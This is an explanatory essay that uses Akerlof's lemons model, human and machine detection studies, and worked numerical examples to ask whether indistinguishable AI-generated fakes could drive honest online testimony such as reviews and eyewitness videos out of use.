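# Does indistinguishable AI content destroy the value of honest online testimony?

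## What is the claim, and what would count as a collapse?

Online testimony is an account of fact or experience that readers find online and cannot check for themselves, such as a restaurant review, a news report, a job application or a phone video of an accident. Some of it has always been false, but generative AI makes it much easier for anyone to produce a false account that looks honest. A common fear is that readers will respond by discounting all testimony and that honest sources will give up. The reasoning comes from George Akerlof's 1970 economic model of the used-car market, which showed how buyers who cannot recognise a bad car, or "lemon", can drive good cars out of the market.

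A case from January 2026 illustrates the worry. Federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti. Bystanders filmed the scene, and the German broadcaster DW gave their clips as an example of authentic footage that AI fakes could overshadow. On 28 January a Facebook page posted another video of the same moment, with a caption calling it "AI enhanced". *Fact Check* (2026), from the US fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that an AI tool had made the video from a real clip, adding a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks so that Pretti's own handgun seemed to go off in an agent's hand just before the shooting. People also suspected that a genuine video of Pretti kicking a federal vehicle was AI-made. LatestLY's *Is Video of Alex Pretti Kicking US Federal Vehicle AI-Generated?* (2026), citing the fact-checkers at Snopes, rated it authentic. Someone who saw all of these videos in a feed had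 the footage, a caption and an account name to judge them by.

Honest online testimony has one value to its readers and another to its source, and the two can diverge. Its value to a reader making a decision is how much better the decision turns out, on average, with the report than without it. Its value to the source is whatever the source gets from giving it, such as money, attention or the satisfaction of being believed.

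Suppose a diner can eat at a familiar place, worth 5 on some scale of enjoyment, or try a new one that is equally likely to be good, worth 10, or bad, worth 0. With no information, either choice is worth 5 on average. An honest review sends the diner to the new place when it is good and back to the old one when it is bad, for an average of 7.5, so the review adds 2.5. Now suppose half of all reviews come from fabricators who praise everything. A praised place then has only a two-in-three chance of being good, and a review adds 1.25 on average. With nine fabricators for every honest reviewer, it adds 0.25. The value falls because the diner cannot tell the honest reviews from the fabricated ones, even though the honest ones are as accurate as before.

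Economists call it pooling when honest and deceptive sources look alike to the reader, who has to discount both equally. Under separation, the reader can tell them apart by something observable, which can lie outside the content. One example is provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. In a content credential, this record is cryptographically signed and attached to the file. Another is a costly signal, an action that shows honesty or ability because it is harder or more expensive for a dishonest or less able source, such as posting a deposit that liars forfeit. The reader may also know the newspaper that published the content. People can therefore have good reason to believe a clip even if they are very bad at judging it by looking.

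### Five different claims

Talk of AI destroying trust online tends to mix five claims:

- Average trust falls: people believe less of what they meet online.
- Unverified reports become less useful: readers who rely on them decide less well than before.
- Honest sources earn less from what they publish.
- Honest sources leave, or stop bothering.
- Verified sources lose value too.

Most public warnings concern average trust. In Mother Jones (2026), the AI-content expert Jeremy Carrasco said the deeper harm of fake war footage is that people begin to doubt real footage too. The law professor Salomé Viljoen, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a wider problem in which fakes imitate real work and drown it out, and people falsely accuse real work of being fake. These complaints are serious, but a fall in average trust can also be harmless. If the web fills up with junk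 that everyone recognises as junk, people rightly trust the average item less, but an honest review keeps its full value.

A lemons collapse is more specific and requires three steps. Unverified reports become less useful, honest sources therefore gain less by making them, and those sources leave. The remaining reports then deserve even less belief. The general name for this process is adverse selection, and it can stop partway. A collapse is the extreme case, in which honest sources have left and readers ignore the channel altogether. If reviews lost half their usefulness while unpaid reviewers kept writing them for enjoyment, readers would be worse off, but the channel would not have collapsed.

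Verified sources need not lose value. In the restaurant example, a review the diner knows to be honest still adds 2.5, however many fabricators there are. Its advantage over an unverified review, the verification premium, is 1.25 when half the reviews are fabricated and 2.25 when nine in ten are. So the testimony of strangers could collapse while a trusted newspaper gained business. Verified sources would suffer only if readers came to doubt the verification itself or gave up on the subject. An experiment that gave readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* a real-or-AI image quiz offers evidence on which of these happens.

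Much also depends on whether readers ever learn that a post misled them. A restaurant meal is an experience good, meaning that the buyer learns its quality after using it. A diner misled by a review finds out at the meal and can trust the site less next time. With a credence good, the buyer seldom or never learns the quality, and much online testimony is similar. Someone who watches a clip of an airstrike on another continent will probably never discover whether it was genuine, and so can't use that experience to judge the source in future.

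### AI-made and deceptive

The argument is about whether testimony is honest, which is a separate question from whether a person or an AI wrote it. The UK Department for Business and Trade defines a fake review as one that does not reflect a genuine experience of the product and aims to mislead. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under this definition, a person can write a fake review for a reward without AI. It also notes that a real customer can use a chatbot to describe a real experience. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) adds the examples of writers who have a model rephrase a draft because English is their second language and writers who only want their grammar fixed.

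Some videos also mix real and AI-generated footage. CBS News reported on a video of fires in Beirut that opened with AI footage. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a US advocacy group that had reposted it, replied that only the first few seconds were AI-generated and the rest was real. CBS had verified dozens of authentic videos from Lebanon, some showing large fires. A viewer who spotted the fake opening and concluded that there were no fires would have been more mistaken than one who believed the whole video.

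For the lemons argument, content is indistinguishable if readers cannot judge its *honesty* from the content itself better than by chance. Nearly all the experiments measure whether people can tell that AI made the content. The two are equivalent only because the experimenters treat every AI item as fake and every human item as genuine.

### How well people can tell

People cannot tell real short product reviews from generated ones. Meng and colleagues showed 288 UK adults 50 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods, 25 of them real and 25 written by OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The researchers had prompted the model to copy habits they found in real reviews, including typing errors. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They accepted 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones, so their judgment that a review was real was almost no evidence that it was. The more stars a real review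 gave, the more often participants called it fake, with a rank correlation of −0.72 between rating and accuracy. The study used only one model and 50 reviews, but other studies have found similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, including one in which 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews correctly 53.2% of the time. Only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were statistically above chance.

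That last figure overstates the case somewhat. Ramos calculates the margin of error from the number of people judging, and several studies had fewer than ten. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet this method does not count them as better than chance. Some readers are good at spotting AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of machine authorship, cites work in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy. It also cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants scored only 50–52% on self-presentations. Warning people helps as well, at least in conversation. In one small study in Ramos's review, people who knew their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for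 those who did not know.

People do better with pictures, though less so against the best generators. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 lay adults the kind of photographs used to support refund or insurance claims, such as spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. Overall accuracy was 64.8%. Participants caught 93% of the images from the weakest of six generators, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of those from the two strongest, no better than guessing. They also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs and 51.3% of the genuine receipts, often citing creases and warping that real receipts have. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found 54% accuracy among 165 users on deliberately hard cases.

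The largest test is older. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed 287,000 judgements that 12,500 players of a Microsoft quiz made in August 2024. Of those judgements, 62% were correct. The three images that players misjudged most were all real photographs, and only 12.6% recognised one of them, a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, as genuine.

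Results for video are similar. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes each, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 63.5% of the real clips and 61.5% of the AI ones. The weakest quarter averaged 45% and the strongest 82%, though beforehand the two groups had expected to score 59% and 64%. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 viewers on 36 clips, and the viewers got 60% right. They caught 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image but only 43% of those made from a text prompt alone, and they recognised real nature footage as real about 48% of the time. The best overall human score comes from *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 people reached 75.3% on a set that paired real videos with mostly partial manipulations.

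The word "indistinguishable" fits short reviews and images from the strongest generators. It is still an exaggeration for video, though 62% accuracy gives a viewer little to act on. Laboratory scores may also overstate people's ability to detect fakes, because participants know that some items are fake and are looking for them. On the other hand, the tests omit the account history and corroborating reports that a careful reader would use. The generators in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are unlikely to be easier to detect.

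Mistaking real material for fake deserves as much attention as missing fakes, because it harms honest sources. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked participants which way they leaned when they could not decide about an image. In the group that had judged everyday scenes, 70% leaned towards "AI-generated", compared with 89% in the group that had judged more sensitive scenes. This tendency creates an opportunity for the liar's dividend, the benefit a wrongdoer gains by calling true evidence fake.

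### How well machines can tell

"Hidden Persuaders" describes fake reviews in its subtitle as indistinguishable to machines as well as humans. The machines it tested were seven general-purpose chatbots, which scored between 36% and 50% and caught about 9% of the fakes. Purpose-built detectors can do far better. Jabarian and Imas tested four of them on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, and on matching texts from four language models. The best detector, the commercial product Pangram, wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human-written Amazon reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the generated ones. On restaurant reviews, it wrongly flagged under 1% and missed at most 2%. RoBERTa, an open-source detector, did much worse, wrongly flagging 31% of the genuine Amazon reviews and 52% of the genuine restaurant reviews.

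The two studies used different reviews, and those in Jabarian and Imas's study were easier for detectors. Its genuine Amazon reviews average 80 words, against 36 for the real ones in Meng and colleagues' test, and its models were not told to add typing errors. Its headline error rates also use thresholds tuned on the same texts being scored. Still, Pangram largely held up on passages under 50 words and on text put through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI prose to evade detection. For text, then, it is safer to say that readers cannot identify AI writing than to say that it is undetectable.

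The evidence on images is less encouraging. The four general AI models that Tan and colleagues tested never rejected a genuine photograph, but they caught on average only 5.9% of the images from the generator that fooled people most. Three specialised detectors caught between 0% and 9.2% of all the synthetic images. Those detectors come from papers published between 2020 and 2023, so their failure against much newer generators is weak evidence about current detectors. Roca and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy for Microsoft's own detector on the older images in their quiz. People beat every automated method on the partly faked videos in *FakeParts*.

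Even an excellent detector of AI text informs only whoever runs it. A shopping site that screens its reviews can tell AI text from human text, while customers reading the same page cannot. The check also doesn't establish whether a review is honest. A genuine customer who had a chatbot write up the experience may fail it, while a paid reviewer who types out a lie by hand will pass.

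## How does the lemons argument work, and when does it end in collapse?

The lemons argument concerns what honest sources do once readers discount them as heavily as they discount liars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, developed it using used cars, which he chose because they are easy to picture. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the Nobel prize he shared for this work, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

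### Akerlof's used cars

Nobody knows whether a new car will turn out to be good or a lemon. After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but a second-hand buyer does not. Good and bad used cars therefore sell for the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who may prefer to keep it. The average car on offer then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars decide not to sell. Akerlof compares this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. The comparison is imperfect because people can presumably tell good coins from bad ones, whereas only the seller knows which cars are lemons.

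He sets up a market with many grades of car to show how far the process can go. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. A car of quality 1 is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so both gain if it sells for 1.25. If everyone could see quality and the buyers had enough money, the buyers would end up with all the cars, for an average gain of half a unit per car.

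Now suppose that only the owners know the quality, and that the going price is 1.

1. Owners sell only the cars that are worth 1 or less to them, so the quality on offer runs from 0 to 1.
2. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5.
3. A buyer values that average car at 0.75, which is less than the price, and declines.

Cutting the price to 0.75 does not help, because owners of cars of quality between 0.75 and 1 withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. Raising the price to 2 brings out every car, but the average one is then worth only 1.5 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, a quarter less than the price. So no car trades at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

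Akerlof concludes from this that when sellers are dishonest, cheated buyers lose money and society also loses the honest business that never takes place. An individual seller can do little about this, because selling better goods mainly raises the average quality, which rewards all sellers, including the bad ones.

### When some trade survives

In the example, whether the market collapses completely depends on how much more buyers value cars than owners do. The average car on offer is half as good as the best one on offer, so buyers would need to value cars at twice what owners do to accept the going price. The market disappears at one and a half times, but every car can trade at twice or more.

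Whether the market collapses also depends on how bad the worst cars are. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, and buyers still value cars at one and a half times their quality. At a price of 2, all the owners sell, so the average car has a quality of 1.5 and is worth 2.25 to a buyer, more than the price. Every car sells, although buyers know no more about any particular car than before.

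A market can also collapse only partly. Kirstein and Kirstein (2007), in *Iterative Reasoning in an Experimental "Lemons" Market*, consider buyers who value every unit at a fixed amount more than its seller does. With their numbers, a perfectly rational buyer makes a low offer, and only the worst third of the goods are sold. Ignorance of quality is therefore not enough to end all trade. Trade vanishes when the gain from each exchange is small compared with the spread in quality, and when the worst goods are close to worthless.

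Later theory and data mostly suggest that lemons markets shrink rather than collapse. The economist Charles Wilson showed in 1980 that a lemons market can have several equilibria, meaning states that nobody has a reason to leave. A high price can bring out good cars, which justifies the price, while a low price in the same market keeps them away. In 1982 Eric Bond compared pickup trucks bought used with similar trucks still owned by their first buyers, and found that those bought used needed no more maintenance. Akerlof's own figures on health insurance, which the people most likely to fall ill are keenest to buy, also show a smaller market rather than an empty one. In a 1956 national survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31% of those over 65.

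Buyers usually know something about quality, and even imperfect information can keep trade from collapsing. Hämäläinen (2024), in *Information requirement for efficient decentralized screening*, models buyers who see a steady flow of offers, each with an imperfect sign of quality, and derives how much information they need for trade to be efficient. Changing who knows what can even reverse the result. Barreda-Tarrazona, García-Gallego and colleagues (2016), in *Exchange markets with endogenous quality*, argue that low quality can increase trade when both sides choose the quality of what they bring and neither sees the other's.

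Markets also develop defences. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences, and Michael Spence later worked out the theory of costly signals. A merchant who can recognise good cars and vouch for them can earn up to the full difference between a car's value to its owner and its value to a buyer. Demand for this service grows as buyers become more afraid of lemons.

### From cars to reports

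Howell's *AI-generated lemons* applies the argument to AI text in scientific journals and on social media. Its main concern is that a mass of easily produced, low-quality text will crowd out better writing. It suggests that readers will find it easier to recognise human work by a credible signal from its producer than by the text. The "lemon" in that version is machine-written or poor text, whereas for online testimony it is a false report, whoever or whatever wrote it.

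Most online testimony also has no price. Readers pay with belief, by acting on what they read, and a numerical example can show what follows. Suppose people post reports that a bridge is closed. A driver who takes the detour saves 10 minutes if the report is true and loses 15 if it is false. Ignoring the report gains and loses nothing. If a report has probability q of being true, acting on it is worth, on average,

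10q − 15(1 − q) = 25q − 15 minutes.

This is zero at q = 0.6. Below that, drivers do better to ignore the reports, which are then worth nothing to them.

With 90 honest reports and 10 deceptive ones, q is 0.9 and a report is worth 7.5 minutes. If the 90 honest reports keep coming however many deceptive ones appear, the channel becomes worthless only when deceptive reports reach 60. At that point, 90 out of 150 reports are true and q has fallen to 0.6.

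Now suppose that honest posters care about being useful, and that the number of honest reports is always 12 times the value of a report in minutes. With 10 deceptive reports, nothing seems to change, because a value of 7.5 minutes brings out 90 honest reports, and 90 honest reports keep the value at 7.5 minutes. But each extra deceptive report now discourages honest posters as well as misleading drivers. With 15 deceptive reports, the channel settles at 60 honest ones, so four reports in five are true and a report is worth 5 minutes.

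One more deceptive report, the 16th, causes a collapse. The 60 honest reports are then worth slightly too little to keep all 60 coming, so about 57 arrive in the next round, and those are worth even less. If posters adjust round by round, the number of honest reports goes 60, 57, 54, 52, 49, 46, 43, 38, 31, 19 and then 0. Because the decline is slow at first, someone watching the early rounds might take it for a minor problem.

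The exact tipping point comes from a short calculation. If H is the number of honest reports and D the number of deceptive ones, then q = H/(H + D), and the channel can sustain itself only where

H = 12 × (25H/(H + D) − 15),

which rearranges to H² − (120 − D)H + 180D = 0. This equation has a solution only while D is below about 15.2. At that point 77% of reports are still true and each is still worth 4.4 minutes. The channel fails long before drivers have any reason to ignore it, because too few honest posters find it worth their while to continue.

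| Deceptive reports | Value of a report if 90 honest ones always come | Honest reports if supply follows value | Value of a report in that case | Verification premium in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 107 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 90 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 6.4 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column shows the verification premium, which here is how much more time a notice from the highway authority saves than an anonymous post. The notice always saves 10 minutes, so the premium is 2.5 minutes with 10 deceptive posts and the full 10 after the collapse. Anyone who can vouch for reports is like the merchant who can recognise good cars.

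Below the tipping point the equation has two solutions, the kind of multiplicity Wilson described. With 10 deceptive reports, the channel can sustain either 90 honest ones or 20. The lower figure is a threshold. If a temporary disruption pushes the number of honest reports below 20, it continues falling to zero, but if the number stays above 20, it recovers towards 90. A short disruption can therefore cause the channel to collapse even if the number of liars doesn't change.

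The example's least certain assumption is how strongly honest sources react. Suppose that 45 of the 90 honest reports come from people who enjoy posting and would do so whatever a report is worth, while the number of other honest reports still rises and falls with that value, but at half the earlier rate. Then the value of a report declines gradually, without a sudden break, and reaches zero at 30 deceptive reports. At that point drivers ignore the channel even though 45 people are still posting the truth on it. Readers lose as much as they would in a sudden collapse, but the channel can recover as soon as the number of liars falls.

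The number of deceptive reports needed to make honest ones worthless also depends on how much harm each one does. It would take 180 deceptive reports to make 90 honest ones worthless if each wasted 5 minutes, but only 10 if each wasted 90 minutes. The diner's restaurant reviews never became completely worthless, because the diner had no initial preference between the two places and even a weak hint was useful. A reader with a good default, such as the usual road or the usual doctor, needs much better evidence before acting on a stranger's word.

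The example also keeps the number of deceptive reports fixed. In practice, more people can lie when lying is easy, and liars can give up when nobody believes them. Economists including Joseph Stiglitz and Máximo Ventura-Bolet have modelled the online information market more fully.

### Lemons in the laboratory

Michael Lynch, Ross Miller, Charles Plott and Russell Porter ran 21 experimental markets with students in Massachusetts and California, and described them at the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* in 1984. Buyers and sellers sat in separate rooms and traded over citizens' band radio. Sellers could deliver either "Regular" or "Super" units. A Super usually cost the seller 100 more in play money than a Regular, but it was worth over 100 more to the buyer. For example, a buyer's third purchase was worth 270 as a Super and 150 as a Regular. Both sides therefore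 stood to gain from trading Supers.

Lynch, Miller and colleagues (1986), in *Experimental Studies of Markets with Buyers Ignorant of Quality Before Purchase*, ran experimental markets, in some of which sellers could advertise a high-quality "Super" and deliver a low-quality "Regular" without penalty. Inexperienced buyers at first paid high prices in the hope of Supers, received Regulars and made heavy losses. The researchers reported that if sellers could not develop reputations, the market would consist entirely of poor-quality goods. A rule requiring truthful labels was enough to make sellers supply good quality, but the wish for repeat custom was not. Dunkle, Isaac and Solimine (2022), in *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets*, updated the experiment and found strong support for the original results. Giving sellers fixed identities that buyers could recognise did not by itself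 make the market efficient.

These markets lost their good products but did not shut down, because a Regular, the lower-quality product, was still worth buying at a low enough price. A channel for testimony cannot survive in the same way by offering reports that readers know are false, even at a low price, because a false report that a bridge is closed is worse than no report.

Kirstein and Kirstein tested total collapse more directly. In their experiment with 248 students, quality ran from 0 to 1, and a good was worth three times its quality to the seller and four times to the buyer. A perfectly rational buyer would offer nothing. When participants played the game once, they offered €1.31 on average, and sellers accepted 46% of the offers. In a separate group that played 20 rounds, sellers still accepted 31%, though by the final rounds the average price had gradually fallen to about half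 its level in the single-round game.

The market survived at the buyers' expense. In the one-shot game, buyers lost €0.21 on average, while sellers gained €0.34. Of the 97 buyers who wrote down their reasoning when asked, 57 showed no sign of working out what quality to expect. Only 11 followed the logic for at least two steps, realising that a given offer would attract only the goods worth less than it. Those 11 offered €0.29 on average.

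Other experiments fit this pattern. Csongradi (2024) ran 11 simulated markets with 294 students of business information technology. When only sellers knew the quality, trade fell less than earlier findings had suggested and then partly recovered, though it remained below the efficient level. In *Experimenting with Dynamic Adverse Selection*, participants should have changed their behaviour as time passed, but about two-thirds never did, even after extensive experience.

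A market may therefore keep going because buyers have not understood their position. People might likewise keep reading and acting on online testimony that they would do better to ignore, so heavy use of a channel is weak evidence that it still has value.

Some trade can also survive because some bad sellers have a reason to be honest. In *Meet the lemons*, Siegenthaler (2017) studied markets in which sellers could describe their goods for free and without commitment. These descriptions can partly separate good sellers from bad ones when trading partners are hard to find, because a bad seller who admits to low quality has a better chance of finding a buyer. Someone who posts a fake review or a staged video has less to gain from admitting it, since few readers want testimony they know is false.

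### Do people discount doubtful messages correctly?

The bridge example assumes that drivers know what share of reports is false and respond accordingly. Two experiments from 2026 test whether people can do this.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, gave 330 people 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were right about 90% of the time and the bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and participants had to learn this from experience.

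Participants handed over fewer decisions when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups with no information or partial information about the systems, people handed over 60% of decisions when three systems were bad and 33% when nine were. Handing over was a good choice with three bad systems but a very poor one with nine. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds. If readers of testimony behave similarly, they will be too suspicious of a mostly honest channel and too trusting of a mostly dishonest one.

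Partial information helped people choose better systems, though it did not change how often they used them. Some groups saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones. With three bad systems in the pool of ten, participants who saw the scores got roughly one more answer right in every ten, and with six they still did clearly better. With nine, there was no significant gain. This is largely because a high score became a weaker sign of quality. When three systems are bad, eight have high scores and only one of them is bad. When nine are bad, four have high scores and three of them are bad. An imperfect mark of quality therefore becomes less useful as lemons multiply, even if it gets no easier to fake. The experiment kept prices and the supply of systems fixed, so it shows how users respond to lemons but not whether good suppliers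 leave.

Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, come closer to testimony with a game called Trading Envelopes. Of 200 envelopes, half contained $5 and half were empty. A sender with an empty envelope could label it truthfully or claim that it contained $5, and earned $3 if the receiver opened it. Full envelopes always carried a truthful label. Of the senders with empty envelopes, 57% lied, so 64% of the envelopes labelled as full contained $5.

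Each receiver named the lowest price at which they would sell such an envelope unopened. They also priced a lottery ticket with the same odds and payoffs, which showed what the envelope would be worth to them if they knew the share of liars and calculated correctly. The average prices were almost identical, at $3.16 for the envelope and $3.13 for the ticket, so receivers as a group discounted the doubtful label by about the right amount.

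Individual receivers did much worse. Among those who got no help, the two prices differed by 77 cents on average, though some of that gap may be noise in how people price lottery tickets. Telling receivers the true share of liars, giving them a tool that calculated the odds, or doing both reduced the average error by 12 to 18 cents. None of these reductions was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

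Lying was profitable and carried no penalty, yet 43% of senders told the truth. The usual lemons model can't explain their honesty because it assumes that people care only about outcomes. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) build a version in which people also care about what they say, so they have a reason not to lie even when nobody can punish them. Such people resemble the 45 in the bridge example who report the truth whether or not they gain from it.

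The receivers' mistakes would also make the tipping point less sharp. Their guesses about the share of liars averaged 56%, close to the truth, but typically varied by about 21 percentage points either way. A receiver at the trusting end of that range would put the chance of a full envelope at 74%, and one at the suspicious end would put it at 57%. If drivers' judgments of reports about the bridge varied as much, a driver at the trusting end would take the detour, expecting to save 3.5 minutes, and one at the suspicious end would ignore the report. Honest posters would then lose their audience gradually, starting with the most suspicious readers, while the most trusting would keep acting on reports even after it was no longer worthwhile.

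## What changes when lies cost almost nothing and readers pay nothing?

In Akerlof's used-car market, owners of good cars don't sell because their cars are worth more to them than the price they would get. Someone who films an accident and posts the clip gives up only a little time, and viewers watch it for free. Differences like these change how the lemons argument applies to testimony, and some of them make a collapse less likely.

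Poor goods can still sell if the price is low enough, but online testimony is already free, so its price can't fall when readers trust it less. However, a witness needs far less reward to post than a car owner needs to sell, so a loss of trust that would drive sellers out of a car market may still leave plenty of people posting.

Professional sources mostly earn money from attention, because advertisers pay when people look at a page, whether or not they believe it. This income keeps an honest publisher in business while its readers grow more doubtful, but it also rewards a liar nobody believes, as long as people click.

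Many honest people post without pay, which also slows a collapse, but many people who spread falsehoods are unpaid too. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*, reports Stiglitz's example of vaccines, where scientists run a trial and publish a paper while opponents of vaccination post constantly.

Independent reports can also support each other. In the restaurant example, with half of all reviews fabricated, one favourable review meant a two-in-three chance that the new place was good. If three separate people all praise it, the chance rises to 89%, and with five it rises to 97%. Even if nine reviewers in ten are fabricators, 28 unanimous reviews bring it to 95%. But if one person wrote all of the reviews, they provide no more evidence than a single review, and a chatbot makes it easy to write 28. Corroboration protects a channel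 only if there is evidence, such as a record of separate purchases, that the witnesses are separate people.

Much testimony is a credence good, meaning that readers can't easily judge its quality even after relying on it. They may therefore keep believing a channel that has become worthless, or abandon one that is still mostly honest. Because belief doesn't fall as reliably when lies increase, a visible collapse is less likely, and liars can mislead people for longer.

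### The limit on deception

A liar who wants to be believed has less reason to lie as readers become more suspicious. Suppose a liar gains b if a fake is believed and pays k to make and post it. If the chance of being believed is p, the average profit is pb − k. New liars enter as long as this is positive, and they stop when

p = k/b.

If a successful fake earns $10 and each fake costs $2 to make, liars keep posting them until only 20% succeed. If each costs one cent, they keep posting until only 0.1% succeed. As the cost falls towards zero, so does the chance of being believed.

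In the bridge example, suppose 90 honest reports always arrive, and liars gain whenever a driver takes a pointless detour. While more than 60% of reports are true, drivers act on all of them, so every fake succeeds and more liars enter. Once there are 60 fakes, drivers gain nothing on average from acting, and some stop. The market settles when drivers act on a fraction k/b of reports. If they acted on more, new liars would enter and make the reports not worth acting on.

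So three reports in five stay true, however cheap faking becomes. But when a fake costs one cent, drivers act on only one report in a thousand, true or fake. Someone who posts honestly just to be useful will stay only if the effort of posting is at most a thousandth of the satisfaction of being believed. Most of these posters will leave, and some liars will leave too, because fewer honest reports can support fewer fakes. If 45 people post the truth for its own sake, the channel ends up with those 45 and 30 liars, and it is worth nothing to drivers.

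The cost k covers more than producing the content. A liar also needs an account the site has not blocked, a way to reach readers and perhaps a willingness to risk punishment. AI can make the text or video almost free without lowering the other costs, in which case belief falls but does not reach zero.

### Careless readers and liars who want confusion

The result depends on readers becoming more suspicious as lies multiply. Suppose one reader in fifty believes everything. A lie worth $10 earns 20 cents on average even if nobody else believes it, so anyone who can make one for a cent will keep making them. The number of fakes passes 60, and careful readers ignore the channel completely. Lying stops being profitable only when the same few careless readers are spread across so many fakes that each one earns less than a cent.

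Careless readers are probably common. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people still let AI systems make about a third of their decisions when nine in ten of the systems were bad.

The result also depends on liars wanting to be believed. Such liars stop using a channel that nobody believes, but someone who wants drivers to ignore a true warning gains when belief falls, so has no reason to stop at 60 fakes. If fakes cost a cent each, this person could make 90 honest reports worthless for 60 cents.

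### The Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model

Liars who earn from advertising can also profit without being believed, as long as people see what they publish. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models a market in which news producers choose how much true and false material to publish. Readers pay nothing, and producers earn advertising money in proportion to the time readers spend on their material.

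A share ω of readers is informed. They recognise lies immediately and without effort, and spend time only on true material. The uninformed readers cannot tell lies from true material and spend time on both. A lie costs a fraction θ of what a true item costs to produce.

Suppose that nobody is lying yet and that both groups value new information equally. A true item attracts everyone, so call its revenue 1 and its cost 1. A lie attracts only the uninformed, so it earns 1 − ω and costs θ. Lying doesn't pay if the cost is higher than the revenue, which means that

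ω + θ > 1.

Suppose 40% of readers are informed and a lie costs 0.7. A lie earns only 0.6, from the 60% of readers who would fall for it, so producers publish only the truth. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this a "truthful equilibrium." If the cost of a lie drops to 0.1, a lie earns six times its cost. Producers start publishing lies, and the market moves to a "truth-lies equilibrium."

Some true material survives because informed readers concentrate on what is left of it. In the model, the time a group spends reading is proportional to the amount of material it considers worth reading, raised to a power σ between 0 and 1. Doubling the material therefore less than doubles the reading time, and each item gets less. As true items become rarer, each one gets more time from informed readers. Producers stop switching to lies when both kinds of item earn the same per unit of cost. The share of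 new material that is false is then

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ)).

When ω is 0.4 and θ is 0.1, the part in square brackets is 0.074, so at least 92.6% of new material is false whatever the value of σ. When σ is 0.5, the value the authors use in their graphs, 99.5% is false. A true item then earns ten times as much as a lie, which exactly covers its higher cost, and informed readers provide 90% of that income.

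The table applies the model's formulas with 40% of readers informed. It uses the paper's illustrative settings for reading time and for how quickly costs rise with output, and it holds the value and basic cost of information fixed.

| Cost of a lie (true item = 1) | Share of new material that is false | Amount of true material (100 = no lies) | Amount of false material, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
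| 0.7 | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 63 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 27 | 307 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10 | 1,842 |

In the last row, informed readers have lost 90% of their true material, although they never believe a lie. Uninformed readers now spread their time over many more items, so each true item earns less from them. Producers busy making lies also pay more to add true items.

In Akerlof's market, buyers' suspicion drives out good sellers. The uninformed readers in this model never become suspicious, and they spend more time reading when there is more material, even if all the extra material is false. Honest producers lose out because lies compete with them for the same audience.

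Suspicion can help honest producers here. Lies earn money only from uninformed readers, so they lose the most revenue if those readers lose interest. Suppose a lie costs 0.5 and uninformed readers come to value new material half as much as informed readers do. Lying is then no longer profitable, and the amount of true material rises to 70 on the table's scale, from 63 when uninformed readers were fully trusting. But if a lie costs 0.1, uninformed readers have to value new material only about 7% as much as informed readers do before producers stop lying.

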